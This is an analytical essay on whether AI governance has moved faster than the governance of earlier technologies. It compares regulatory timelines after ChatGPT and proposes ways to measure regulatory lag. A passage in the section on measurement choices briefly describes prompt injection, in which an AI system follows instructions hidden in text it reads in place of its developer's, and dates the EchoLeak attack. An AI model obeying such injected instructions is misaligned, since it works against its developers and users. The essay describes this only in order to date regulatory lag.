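# Is AI governance faster than the governance of nuclear technology, biotechnology and the internet?

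## The claim that AI is being governed unusually fast

AI governance is the set of rules, standards and institutions that governments and companies use to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. It ranges from legally unenforceable principles to statutes that carry fines. Nearly all of it is recent. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, issued the first AI principles endorsed by national governments, and in 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, the broadest AI statute so far. People who follow the subject closely disagree about whether five years from principles to a statute is quick or slow, and the answer depends on the comparison.

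Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy network, thinks AI governance has developed quickly. In *AI Policies Redux* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), he recalled how governments "raced to develop national AI strategies" and to pass new laws, and he saw "rapid development and sophistication" between the OECD principles and the AI Act. He helped draft several of these frameworks, so he knows them well but also has a stake in them.

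A stronger version of the claim compares AI with older technologies, but it starts the counts at different points. It counts the older technologies from their invention. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers first flew, and the United States created the Federal Communications Commission in 1934, 58 years after Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone. The five-year figure for AI starts at the first set of principles. Counted from 1950, when Alan Turing asked whether machines can think, the AI Act took 74 years.

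Much of the commentary in autumn 2026 took the opposite view, that governments were falling behind AI. On 27 September the New York Times published "As A.I. Accelerates, Governments Are Increasingly Being Left Behind". *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the newspaper interviewed more than 20 lawmakers, technologists and policy experts and concluded that AI has opened one of the widest gaps ever between technology and policymaking. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told the reporters that "there are no adults in this room". On 28 September the political scientist Ian Bremmer released a video, *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (Bremmer, 2026), in which he also described the US and China as heading for confrontation over AI. In November *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (Rosman, 2026) urged South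 Africa to stress-test its economic policies against rapid automation. Three days later *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) warned that "the window to control AI is closing". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had already told a meeting in Geneva in July that AI was advancing faster than governments could measure or regulate it, according to *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

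Jassem (2026) argues in *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new* that important technologies have always troubled regulators, which would make the lag in AI governance ordinary.

Twenty interviews are a respectable basis for a newspaper article, but they record how the gap between policy and the technology feels to the people interviewed, and none of these writers measures that gap. Their comparisons also differ, because Rotenberg compares AI policy in 2025 with AI policy in 2019, whereas the Times compares policy with the technology. Governments could be acting sooner on AI than they did on aviation and still be falling further behind, if AI is changing faster than aircraft did.

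### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pessimists draw on an argument scholars call the pacing problem. Larry Downes summarized it in a much-quoted line from his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) defines it more plainly as a technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations.

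When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it planned to regulate AI by use. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* explains that a system for screening job applicants would face strict obligations and a spam filter would not. General-purpose models followed, of which ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is the best known. One such model can underlie thousands of applications, so no single use reveals its risks. The draft lacked the rules these models needed, and legislators wrote a new chapter partway through the negotiations.

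Downes's sentence seems too strong if taken literally, because it means that law must eventually fall behind however hard legislators work. A statute that prohibits an effect, such as discrimination in hiring, does not go out of date when the software changes. Legislators may also delay deliberately. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed that when an investment is hard to reverse and its returns are uncertain, waiting for information has value, and the same reasoning applies to a law that will be hard to repeal. We therefore cannot tell from the dates alone whether a long lag reflects caution or incapacity.

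David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in the early 1980s, now usually called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, governments could change its course cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. Once the effects are plain, people and firms depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. A participant in the survey reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) gave the example of chatbots, saying that by the time anyone could judge how large language models handle personal data, the market had settled on products that are "hardly compatible" with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2016.

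If lawmaking is simply too slow, the remedy is to speed it up. But if Collingridge is right, passing laws sooner means writing them when legislators know least about the technology. A short lag would then be no evidence of good governance, and might even count slightly against it.

### From principles to enforcement

Much of the disagreement between Rotenberg and the Times goes away once one asks which stage of rulemaking each has in mind.

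*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which proposes a taxonomy of AI regulation, describes soft law as the dominant form in the early years. Soft law includes principles, guidelines, codes of conduct and voluntary commitments, none of which carries a legal penalty. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, then at Arizona State University, counted 634 AI soft-law programmes worldwide, about nine in ten of which dated from 2017 to 2019. Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

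A binding rule is a legal requirement whose breach an authority can penalise. After adopting a law, people usually don't have to obey it until a later application date. Enforcement comes later still and needs officials with the staff and will to investigate. Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms* drew these distinctions before the AI Act passed, noting that the law would not take effect for at least 18 months after adoption and that nobody could say how it would be enforced. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, saw a risk that the text "ends up being prehistorical".

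The EU went from principles to an adopted statute in five years, so Rotenberg has a good case up to that stage, but the Times has a good case about the later ones. Parekh reports that the EU has delayed some of the Act's key rules on high-risk systems and appointed the Act's 60-member scientific panel only in June 2026, and that the Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people. Rotenberg would probably not object, since he described a similar risk in Communications of the ACM. He divided the history into a period of establishing norms, 2019 to 2024, and a period of implementing and enforcing them, 2025 to 2029, and saw a real risk of moving "sideways or even backward" in the second.

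This works less well for the United States, where Congress is late at the stage of adoption too. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bipartisan bill in April 2026 to require safety testing of AI models. By Parekh's account, it had stalled five months later along with dozens of others, and the chairman of the responsible House committee did not expect a vote on AI legislation before 2027. The country does have soft law. Kornbluh lists industry promises from the Seoul summit of 2024 to the White House accord of September 2026, and judges the experiment in self-regulation a failure. The American response therefore looks fast if these promises count as governance, but there is still no federal statute.

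### Effective rules and durable rules

Speed matters mostly because people hope that early rules will do some good. For a rule to be effective, governments must adopt it, the people it covers must change their behaviour, and the harm that prompted it must decline. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese uses a similar sequence to judge regulation, and argues that the best indicators nearly always measure the last step, the problem that regulators set out to solve.

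Each step can fail separately. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave software-ethics dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. The instruction had no observed effect on their answers. This shows why a count of published codes is weak evidence about conduct, although the sample was small and the exposure brief, so the result does not prove that codes are useless. Most well-known indices of AI governance count laws, strategies and institutions, so they measure the first step.

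Durability, or how long a rule survives without repeal, postponement or weakening, is a separate matter. President Biden's executive order on AI came quickly, less than a year after ChatGPT, but the next administration reversed it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, has lasted three decades despite complaints from members of Congress about its results. A short-lived rule can still be effective if it deals with a temporary danger and then lapses.

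### When old law is enough

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, disputes the assumption in the argument so far that a new technology needs a new law. When critics were calling Congress "way behind" on AI, she replied in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies* (2024) that Congress rarely passes statutes for new technologies and usually has little need to.

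Part of Kreps's case concerns legislators' incentives. They lack expertise, and only 7% of members of the 115th Congress reported a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They also tend to wait for the public to raise the alarm, and for two decades Americans had not named technology when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. Kreps also argues that existing law can cover AI, which she calls "new wine that can fit in older bottles". Courts can apply the Copyright Act of 1976, with its four factors for deciding fair use, to the training of AI models. Nuclear weapons were the exception because they were so novel that no statute fitted them, and Congress had to write the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

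Kreps adds that users, journalists and investors regulate too. In 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, which told people's friends what they had bought on other websites. Almost 70,000 people signed a petition against it, and within weeks Facebook let users switch it off. She presents this as a correction outside any legal framework, but the class action that ended Beacon, with a $9.5 million settlement, depended on existing law, which if anything supports her main thesis.

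Practitioners have since taken a similar position. *No new acronyms required*, from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, argues that the "laws with teeth in 2026" are those already in daily use on privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and cybersecurity. Italy's experience supports this. In spring 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the country's data protection authority used its GDPR powers to block the service temporarily, long before any AI statute was ready.

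The counterargument is that older laws address only older harms. Privacy law let the Italian authority act on ChatGPT's use of personal data, but not on whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. Recent laws can also have gaps. Parekh describes how a 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was not clearly covered by the AI Act, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product's release in Europe. Kreps concedes that, while a visible line separates nuclear from conventional weapons, she sees no comparable threshold that regulators could use to tell when an AI system has become too dangerous. The AI Act does set a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations used in training, but this measures the size of a training run and is at best a rough proxy for danger.

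Her point about public indifference is also out of date. By autumn 2026, according to Parekh, 61% of likely voters in a Times poll opposed building the data centres that AI runs on. Opposing construction is different from demanding safety law, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public never thinks about technology.

Kreps's argument affects any measurement of speed, because the result depends on which laws count as a response. If the GDPR counts as a response to ChatGPT, the EU had its rule years before the product existed. If only a new statute on AI counts, Congress has yet to respond.

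### What European experts expect

The best evidence on what specialists think comes from a Policy Delphi that Ojanen and colleagues ran in mid-2024. In a Delphi study, researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds. The Policy Delphi is a variant designed to bring out disagreements instead of producing a consensus. The researchers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 answered the second, for a total of 29 different people.

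One statement in the first round was that AI will develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps. Some 45% of respondents thought this likely and 36% very likely, for a total of 81%, or about 18 people. Nobody thought it unlikely, and 86% called it undesirable. One dissenter wrote that the claim that regulation lags behind innovation is "an old argument and not universally true", citing laws that do not depend on any particular technology.

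The panel was small and largely self-selected. Roughly one in nine invitees answered the first round, and only two of those respondents came from industry. The panel's answers reflect expectations from a time when the AI Act was barely finished. They cannot show that governments are falling behind or that governments did better with earlier technologies.

The second round is perhaps more useful because it covered what would keep the AI Act flexible and up to date. Eighteen people rated six factors, and sufficient enforcement resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities came first, with 80 of a possible 90 points. A technology-neutral definition of AI, which is drafters' usual answer to the pacing problem, scored 65. These ratings suggest that the bottleneck comes after a law is adopted, which is also the stage that critics of Europe now complain about.

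### The missing comparison

Researchers have often looked to earlier technologies for guidance on AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons they have drawn from the atomic age, including the idea that a disruptive technology briefly makes radical proposals politically possible. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) draws on aviation, biotechnology and the internet, and argues that targeted early rules allowed the last two to flourish. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) discusses several books that look back to the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the industrial revolution, and finds a mismatch in all of them between those with the power to govern AI and those with an interest in doing so.

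These works draw lessons and analogies from history, but as of December 2026 no peer-reviewed study appears to have compared AI's regulatory timeline with those of earlier technologies using one consistent method. Writers who claim that AI governance is moving faster, and those who claim that governments have never been so far behind, still choose their own dates. One counts from a first flight, for example, and another from a set of principles.

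## How to measure regulatory lag

A fair comparison of AI with older technologies has to use the same kinds of dates for each, and five dates are enough for national law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| T0 | Start event: a first demonstration, a public release or a first documented harm |
| T1 | Recognition: the first official document that names the capability or risk |
| T2 | Adoption: lawmakers or regulators adopt the first binding rule |
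| T3 | Application: people have to obey the rule |
| T4 | Enforcement: a regulator has the powers and the staff to act on a breach |

The lags are differences between these dates:

- Recognition lag = T1 − T0
- Response lag = T2 − T1
- Total lag = T2 − T0
- Enforcement lag = T4 − T0

The total lag is the sum of the recognition and response lags, but it helps to measure them separately. A long recognition lag suggests that officials did not notice the technology or did not understand it. A long response lag after early recognition means the delay occurred during lawmaking.

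A law can take effect years after it is adopted. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and amended it in July 2026. According to Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, the amended Act's main obligations for one group of high-risk systems, which includes software for screening job applicants, apply only from 2 December 2027. For AI covered by existing product-safety law, they apply from August 2028. The measured lag for the EU's rule on hiring software is therefore almost three and a half years shorter if it ends at adoption rather than application.

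T4 is the hardest of the five to assign a date to. The statute usually specifies when a regulator gains the power to fine companies, but whether the regulator has enough staff to use that power is a matter of judgement.

A recognition lag is negative when an official document came before the start event. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, so if the proposal counts as recognition, the lag for ChatGPT is −19 months. This does not show foresight, because the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Failure-First, a research project on AI safety failures, found four negative intervals among the 90 failures it dated. In all four, the earlier document was a broad framework that did not anticipate the specific failure. A negative lag is good evidence of anticipation only if the document names the capability, which is why T1 requires a name.

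### A separate clock for treaties

International agreements need their own dates: first formal proposal, signature and entry into force. The time from proposal to signature shows how long governments took to agree on a text, and the time from signature to entry into force shows how long they took to commit to it, usually by ratifying it in their parliaments.

A treaty's signature is the wrong event to use for T2, because governments often sign treaties before ratifying them, and most treaties take effect only after a set number of ratifications. Even then, a treaty binds only the states that have joined, which may not include the countries that matter most, so the date of entry into force means little without a list of members.

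Some agreements never take effect. Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues (2016) studied interstate compacts, which are treaty-like agreements between American states. Of the 43 compacts open to all states, five had only one member each, so technically they had never come into force.

### Choices that change the answer

Even with the dates defined, researchers have to decide what counts as each event, and their decisions can make the same law appear early or late.

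Prompt injection shows how a measured lag depends on the event it is counted from. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, and the system follows them instead of its developer's. *Quantifying the Governance Lag* (Wedd, 2026) dates the first documentation of the problem to September 2022. EchoLeak, the first known attack of this kind on a product in use that required no action by the victim, dates from January 2025. The EU adopted the AI Act 21 months after the problem was first documented and seven months before EchoLeak, though it is debatable whether the Act counts as a rule on prompt injection.

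The length of the lag also depends on whether it is counted from a laboratory demonstration or from public release. Counting from the demonstration makes every lag longer, especially for technologies that took years to reach the public. A comparison should use one kind of start event throughout, or show the results for both. With either start date, a lag calculated from public records is probably too short because, as Wedd points out, developers often discover a weakness months before anyone publishes it.

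The next choice is whether to count general laws. For ChatGPT, the total lag in the EU is about 18 months if only the AI Act counts and about minus six and a half years if the GDPR also counts. A reasonable compromise is to record both the date of the first rule written for the technology and the date a regulator first applied an older law to it. For ChatGPT, the second date is that of Italy's temporary block.

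Datasets of AI policy rarely allow this. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) analysed 684 federal documents from an archive that typically leaves out general laws. They found little coverage of finance and healthcare relative to the sectors' risks, but acknowledge that both are already heavily regulated. A document can also mention AI without regulating it. One of their examples of slow lawmaking, a section on research fellowships in flood forecasting, took 664 days from proposal to enactment and lists AI as a possible research topic. If T2 came from a dataset like this, the measured lag could end at a provision that restricts nobody.

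The lag also depends on which country is measured. The first adopter can be far ahead of the typical one, as US state lotteries show. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025) uses data in which New Hampshire adopted a lottery in 1964 and New Jersey followed in 1971. By 1986, 27 states had one, and by 2013, 44 did. The median state therefore came roughly two decades after the first. The fastest country is an especially poor measure for historical comparisons, because the more countries there are, the sooner one of them is likely to act. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, so a quick first response is easier to find for AI than for nuclear energy.

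Finally, rules differ in whom they cover. A government can attach safety conditions to its research grants much more quickly than it can pass a statute, and the US attached such conditions to grants for genetic engineering in 1976. These conditions bind university laboratories that take the money, but private companies can ignore them. The measured lag is short if the conditions count as the first binding rule, but it may be very long if only a rule that covers everyone counts. Similarly, Liu says that regulators may respond quickly to the robot deployments they can see while most deployments go unreported. Any date for a rule should therefore come with a note of who had to obey it.

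### Countries that are still waiting

Many countries have no binding AI rule yet. Their lags are right-censored, meaning we know only that each lag is longer than the time the country has already waited. Leaving these countries out and taking the median of the rest removes the slowest cases and makes governments look faster than they are.

In an invented example, a new technology reaches five countries in the same month. Three of them adopt a binding rule, after 9, 20 and 32 months. The other two still have no rule when the study ends at month 37. The median of the three completed cases is 20 months, but at month 20 only two of the five countries have a rule.

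The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses all five. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain it for cancer patients, where the event is usually death or relapse. Here the event is a rule, and "survival" means still having none. Each time a country adopts a rule, one calculates the share of waiting countries that go on waiting, and then multiplies these shares together:

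S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every adoption date up to t

In this formula, n is the number of countries waiting just before the date, and d is the number that adopt a rule on that date.

| Month | Countries waiting just before | Countries adopting a rule | Share that go on waiting | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.6 |
| 32 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.4 |

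The estimated median is 32 months, when the curve first falls to 0.5 or below. That is a year longer than the median of the completed cases.

With only five countries, counting to the third gives the same median. The method is more useful when some countries have been observed for less time. Suppose the technology reached one of the two waiting countries only 15 months before the study ended. That country counts among the five at month 9 but drops out after month 15, so the curve falls to 0.8, 0.53 and then 0.27. The median is still 32 months, and the calculation includes that country's 15 months without requiring a guess about what it will do next.

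Sometimes the median can't be estimated. If the original study had ended at month 25, the curve would have stopped at 0.6, and we could say only that the median exceeds 25 months. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example in which fewer than half of one group of glaucoma patients got worse, so that group had no median. It also gives the standard formula for the curve's uncertainty. For the five countries, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.22 at month 32, so the 95% interval around 0.4 runs from roughly zero to above 0.8. We can therefore learn very little from five countries, whichever median we use.

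Political scientists who study the speed of EU lawmaking have met the same problem. Schulz and Koenig (2000) criticised an earlier analysis of how long the Council took to decide on proposals because it left out those still pending, which biased its estimates. Survival analysis deals with this problem. Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, considered the technique particularly suitable for the subject but found serious errors in all four studies that had used it.

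Some of the method's assumptions fit governments badly. It assumes that countries that leave the study are as likely to regulate later as those that remain. This is plausible if the study ends on a certain day, but not if researchers drop a country because it has decided to rely on its existing law. D'Arrigo and colleagues add that cases entering early and late should have the same odds of regulating, but a government that encounters a technology late can copy its neighbours' rules. The calculation also treats events as independent. When the EU adopts a regulation, 27 countries get the same rule on the same day, and counting them as 27 separate decisions would make the result look much more certain than it is.

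Some countries that have not yet regulated may never do so. Statisticians use "cure models", named after patients who will never relapse, to estimate the share of cases in which an event will never happen. Mallinson and Jansa think policy researchers should perhaps use these models more, but warn that a government classed as a permanent non-adopter may still adopt a policy when its politics change.

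### Technologies that drop out of history

Unlike the two waiting countries, technologies that no government ever regulated are usually missing from the data, because histories of regulation start from the rules that exist. Leaving these technologies out shortens the average lag for the same reason that leaving out the two countries did.

Comparisons of regulatory lag also leave out technologies that never became important, and it is harder to guess which way this biases the results. Governments may have ignored these technologies because they were harmless, or regulated them early and contributed to their failure. Nuclear technology, biotechnology and the internet are common comparisons because they turned out to matter. We can compare AI with them, but we cannot treat them as a sample of how governments usually respond to inventions. Start events are also chosen in hindsight. ChatGPT's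 release is an obvious milestone only because so many people went on to use it.

Karch and colleagues measured how much this kind of selection can distort a study. Political scientists who ask why policies spread from state to state have mostly studied policies that did spread, so the researchers compared the 19 interstate compacts that at least 20 states had joined with the full set of 43. The apparent influence of neighbouring states was more than twice as large among the 19 as in the full set, and the apparent influence of a policy's complexity was more than four times as large. Other influences looked too small among the 19. The number of states that had already joined had almost twice the effect in the full set, and the involvement of professional associations seemed to matter only when the other 24 compacts were included.

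These ratios do not carry over to regulatory lag, because the study looked at compacts rather than technologies and at the causes of adoption more than its speed. They do show that the error can be large and can go in either direction. The 664-day figure in Hung and colleagues has a related weakness, because it covers only measures that Congress enacted and leaves out bills that have been pending for longer.

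### Three existing schemes

Researchers have already proposed several ways of measuring the lag for AI. Wedd's Governance Lag Index (GLI) records four dates for each documented AI failure: its first documentation, the first non-binding framework that addresses it, the enactment of a law, and the day a regulator can fine companies or halt deployment. The index is the sum of the intervals between them:

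GLI = (T_framework − T_doc) + (T_enact − T_framework) + (T_enforce − T_enact)

Adding the three intervals cancels the two middle dates and leaves T_enforce − T_doc, which is the enforcement lag measured from a documented failure. The three intervals are more informative than their sum because two failures with the same total lag get the same score, even if official guidance followed one within weeks and the other after years.

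The index's comparison with other industries is its weakest part. For aviation, Wedd gives about 4.5 months, from the first fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018 to March 2019, when aviation authorities grounded the aircraft using powers they already had. For AI, the index measures from when researchers publish a weakness until a regulator enforces a statute requiring a specific defence against it. This difference would make AI look slower than aviation even if its regulators were just as quick. Failure-First, which published Wedd's paper, elsewhere gives 12 to 36 months for aviation, but that is the time it takes to approve a new type of aircraft.

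The data are also at an early stage. The first version had 10 events, which Failure-First called insufficient for statistical conclusions. In the version with 90, only nine had reached enforcement, and the published median of 5.6 years uses only those nine. A Kaplan–Meier median for all 90 would probably be longer and could not be shorter, since every case still waiting for enforcement raises n in the formula. The choice of cases also affects the result, because 69 of the 90 relate in some way to robots, vehicles and other physical machines, which are the project's speciality and have few specific rules.

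Some of the index's dates need correcting. For prompt injection, the 90-event version counts 873 days from documentation to enactment, but it dates enactment to February 2025, when the AI Act's prohibitions began to apply. Counting to the Act's adoption gives about 640 days. Failure-First, in its account of a later version with 133 entries, moved the start of those prohibitions to February 2026, a year too late. It also reported only one fully computable case, whose enforcement was still pending. Wedd calls the index a proposal that needs validation, which seems right.

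Liu's scheme covers embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and is mainly about jobs. Observational lag is the time until a deployment and its effects on people's tasks become visible. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support. Liu usefully excludes public statements and preliminary consultations as responses but counts the opening of a formal review, so institutional lag can end long before there is a binding rule.

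Liu also suggests a signal for warehouses, where a review could begin when the operating hours of autonomous machines rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. These thresholds are illustrative, and Liu reports no measured lags. The scheme depends on companies reporting where they use robots and how the work changes, but no widely adopted public system collects this information yet. The scheme would also be very difficult to apply to the 1940s.

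The T0/T1/T2 framework is the easiest of the three to extend to older technologies. It measures recognition, response and total lag in the US, the EU, the UK and China for six AI milestones, including language models, autonomous vehicles and protein structure prediction. Cases with no binding rule when observation ends in December 2025 are treated as right-censored. T2 is the day a rule takes effect (T3 on the five-date scale), so the lags for Europe are longer than they would be if measured to adoption.

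Six milestones in four jurisdictions give 24 observations, but these are not independent, because one law can end the lag for several milestones. The EU's AI Act did this, so the latest milestone it covered has the shortest lag. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT, so the EU appears to have responded to GPT-4 three and a half months faster, even though it responded to both with the same law.

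## How long binding AI rules took

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the end of 2023 Italy, China, the United States and the European Union had all responded. The time each response took is easier to measure than its significance, because two of the six events below placed few or no duties on anyone.

| Event | Date | Days after ChatGPT | Who had to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order under the GDPR | 30 March 2023 | 120 | OpenAI |
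| China's generative AI measures take effect | 15 August 2023 | 258 | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| US executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | 334 | Federal agencies and, for some reports, developers of the largest models |
| Political agreement on the EU AI Act | 8 December 2023 | 373 | Nobody |
| AI Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 610 | Almost nobody yet |
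| AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 976 | Developers offering such models in the EU |

The Italian order was the quickest and the narrowest. The country's data protection authority told one company, OpenAI, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the grounds: OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, gave out inaccurate information about individuals, and did not check users' ages. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company blocked access from Italy.

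Twelve days later the authority offered to suspend the order. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) gave OpenAI until 30 April to carry out seven measures, including a privacy notice, a way for people to object to training on their data, and an age gate. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. Within five months of ChatGPT's release, a regulator had found breaches, stopped the service and made the company change it. No other response in the table reached enforcement as quickly.

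China published its draft measures on 11 April 2023, the same day as the Italian offer, and the final text on 13 July. These were the first broad rules in the table, because they covered every company offering generative AI to the public and not just one. The final text did not cover models that companies develop or use without offering them to the public, which the draft had partly included.

President Biden's executive order, which lasted fifteen months, mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. Its main demand on companies was that developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests. That demand relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute from the Korean War.

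How long the EU took depends on which date is used. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act 373 days after ChatGPT's release, but that agreement had no legal effect. The Act became law on day 610, and its first prohibitions applied from day 795. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began on day 976, but the Commission could not fine them for another year. Models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply, so the models that caused the alarm in 2023 got the longest grace period. The Commission had proposed the Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release, so the duties for general-purpose models took more than 51 months from proposal to application.

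### Counting from AlexNet or GPT-3

ChatGPT was a new product built on older technology. AlexNet, an image-recognition network that won a competition in September 2012, started the current wave of AI research. OpenAI described GPT-3, a direct ancestor of ChatGPT, in May 2020 and began selling access to it the following month.

| Event | Years from ChatGPT | Years from GPT-3 | Years from AlexNet |
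|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order | 0.3 | 2.8 | 10.5 |
| China's measures take effect | 0.7 | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| US executive order | 0.9 | 3.4 | 11.1 |
| AI Act enters into force | 1.7 | 4.2 | 11.8 |
| AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | 2.7 | 5.2 | 12.8 |

Counting from an earlier event adds the same number of days to every response time, which changes the ratios between countries but not their order. The EU took almost four times as long as China to apply duties to developers when counting from ChatGPT, but only 18% longer when counting from AlexNet. Comparisons among countries are therefore fairly reliable with any starting event, but the choice could determine whether AI governance appears faster or slower than the governance of another technology.

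Measuring from an earlier date also means including older rules. Five days before ChatGPT's release, China adopted rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated text, images, sound and video. They took effect in January 2023, 2.6 years after GPT-3. California began requiring some automated accounts to identify themselves in July 2019, less than seven years after AlexNet.

GPT-3 is probably the fairest starting point for language models. The results of the 2012 image-recognition contest didn't give anyone enough information to draft sensible rules for chatbots. By 2020, customers could buy access to GPT-3, which wrote fluent text, and OpenAI had already delayed the full release of its predecessor, GPT-2, over fears of misuse. Measured from GPT-3, binding rules took 2.6 to 3.2 years in China and about five in the EU.

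### Later laws in Asia and the American states

Other legislatures took longer than the EU to adopt a law, with one exception.

| Law | Adopted (days after ChatGPT) | Applies (days after ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act | March 2024 (469) | May 2024 (518) |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | December 2024 (757) | January 2026 (1,149) |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | May 2025 (910) | June 2025 (917), without penalties |
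| California's SB 53 | September 2025 (1,034) | January 2026 (1,128) |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 (about 1,115) | January 2027 (1,493) |

The exception is Utah, whose law took effect three months before the AI Act entered into force. It is a small law that, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), requires people in regulated occupations to disclose their use of generative AI.

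The Korean statute is much closer to the European one. It places duties on developers and on the businesses that use their models, although the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Japan's law sets up a national AI strategy and asks companies to cooperate, but it carries no penalties, so Japan still has no binding rule under the definition used here. This classification may understate the pressure on Japanese companies. An expert interviewed for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

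California and New York have passed laws regulating the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and all covered developers must report serious safety incidents. New York's law has similar aims but applies only from 1 January 2027.

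These are only the best-known state laws. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reports that the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. Such totals include laws on deepfakes and study commissions as well as rules for developers, and they don't measure how quickly any state responded to a particular capability. They are still strong evidence that American lawmakers acted on AI.

### The United States Congress

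*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes federal AI governance as "executive and voluntary", with binding rules coming from the states and from older laws on particular sectors. Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act in 2020, but *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) classes it as a basis for federal research programmes and coordination. The Act does not set general rules for private companies.

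Since ChatGPT, most successful federal lawmaking on AI has come through the annual defence bill, as Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Congress passes that bill every year, so it is a convenient place to put measures that would otherwise stall. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the version enacted in December 2025. Many promote the use of AI, and others require the Pentagon to write standards for its own systems. The provisions govern the Pentagon, a very large customer of the AI companies, but do not regulate the companies' other business.

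The clearest exception is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms have had to remove such images on request since May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Congress has passed nothing comparable on the safety of AI models. The bipartisan bill by Obernolte and Trahan became public on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft that would also override state laws for three years, according to ML Strategies, a Washington consultancy. A year earlier, Congress had declined to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

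The White House has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

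The Accord came 1,399 days after ChatGPT, which was not quick, but the three months from signature to its first deadline is short compared with any of the statutes. The Accord is soft law, meaning it is not legally binding. An auditor hired under it could still find something useful, and a company that lied to consumers about its audit might face action by the Federal Trade Commission under ordinary consumer law.

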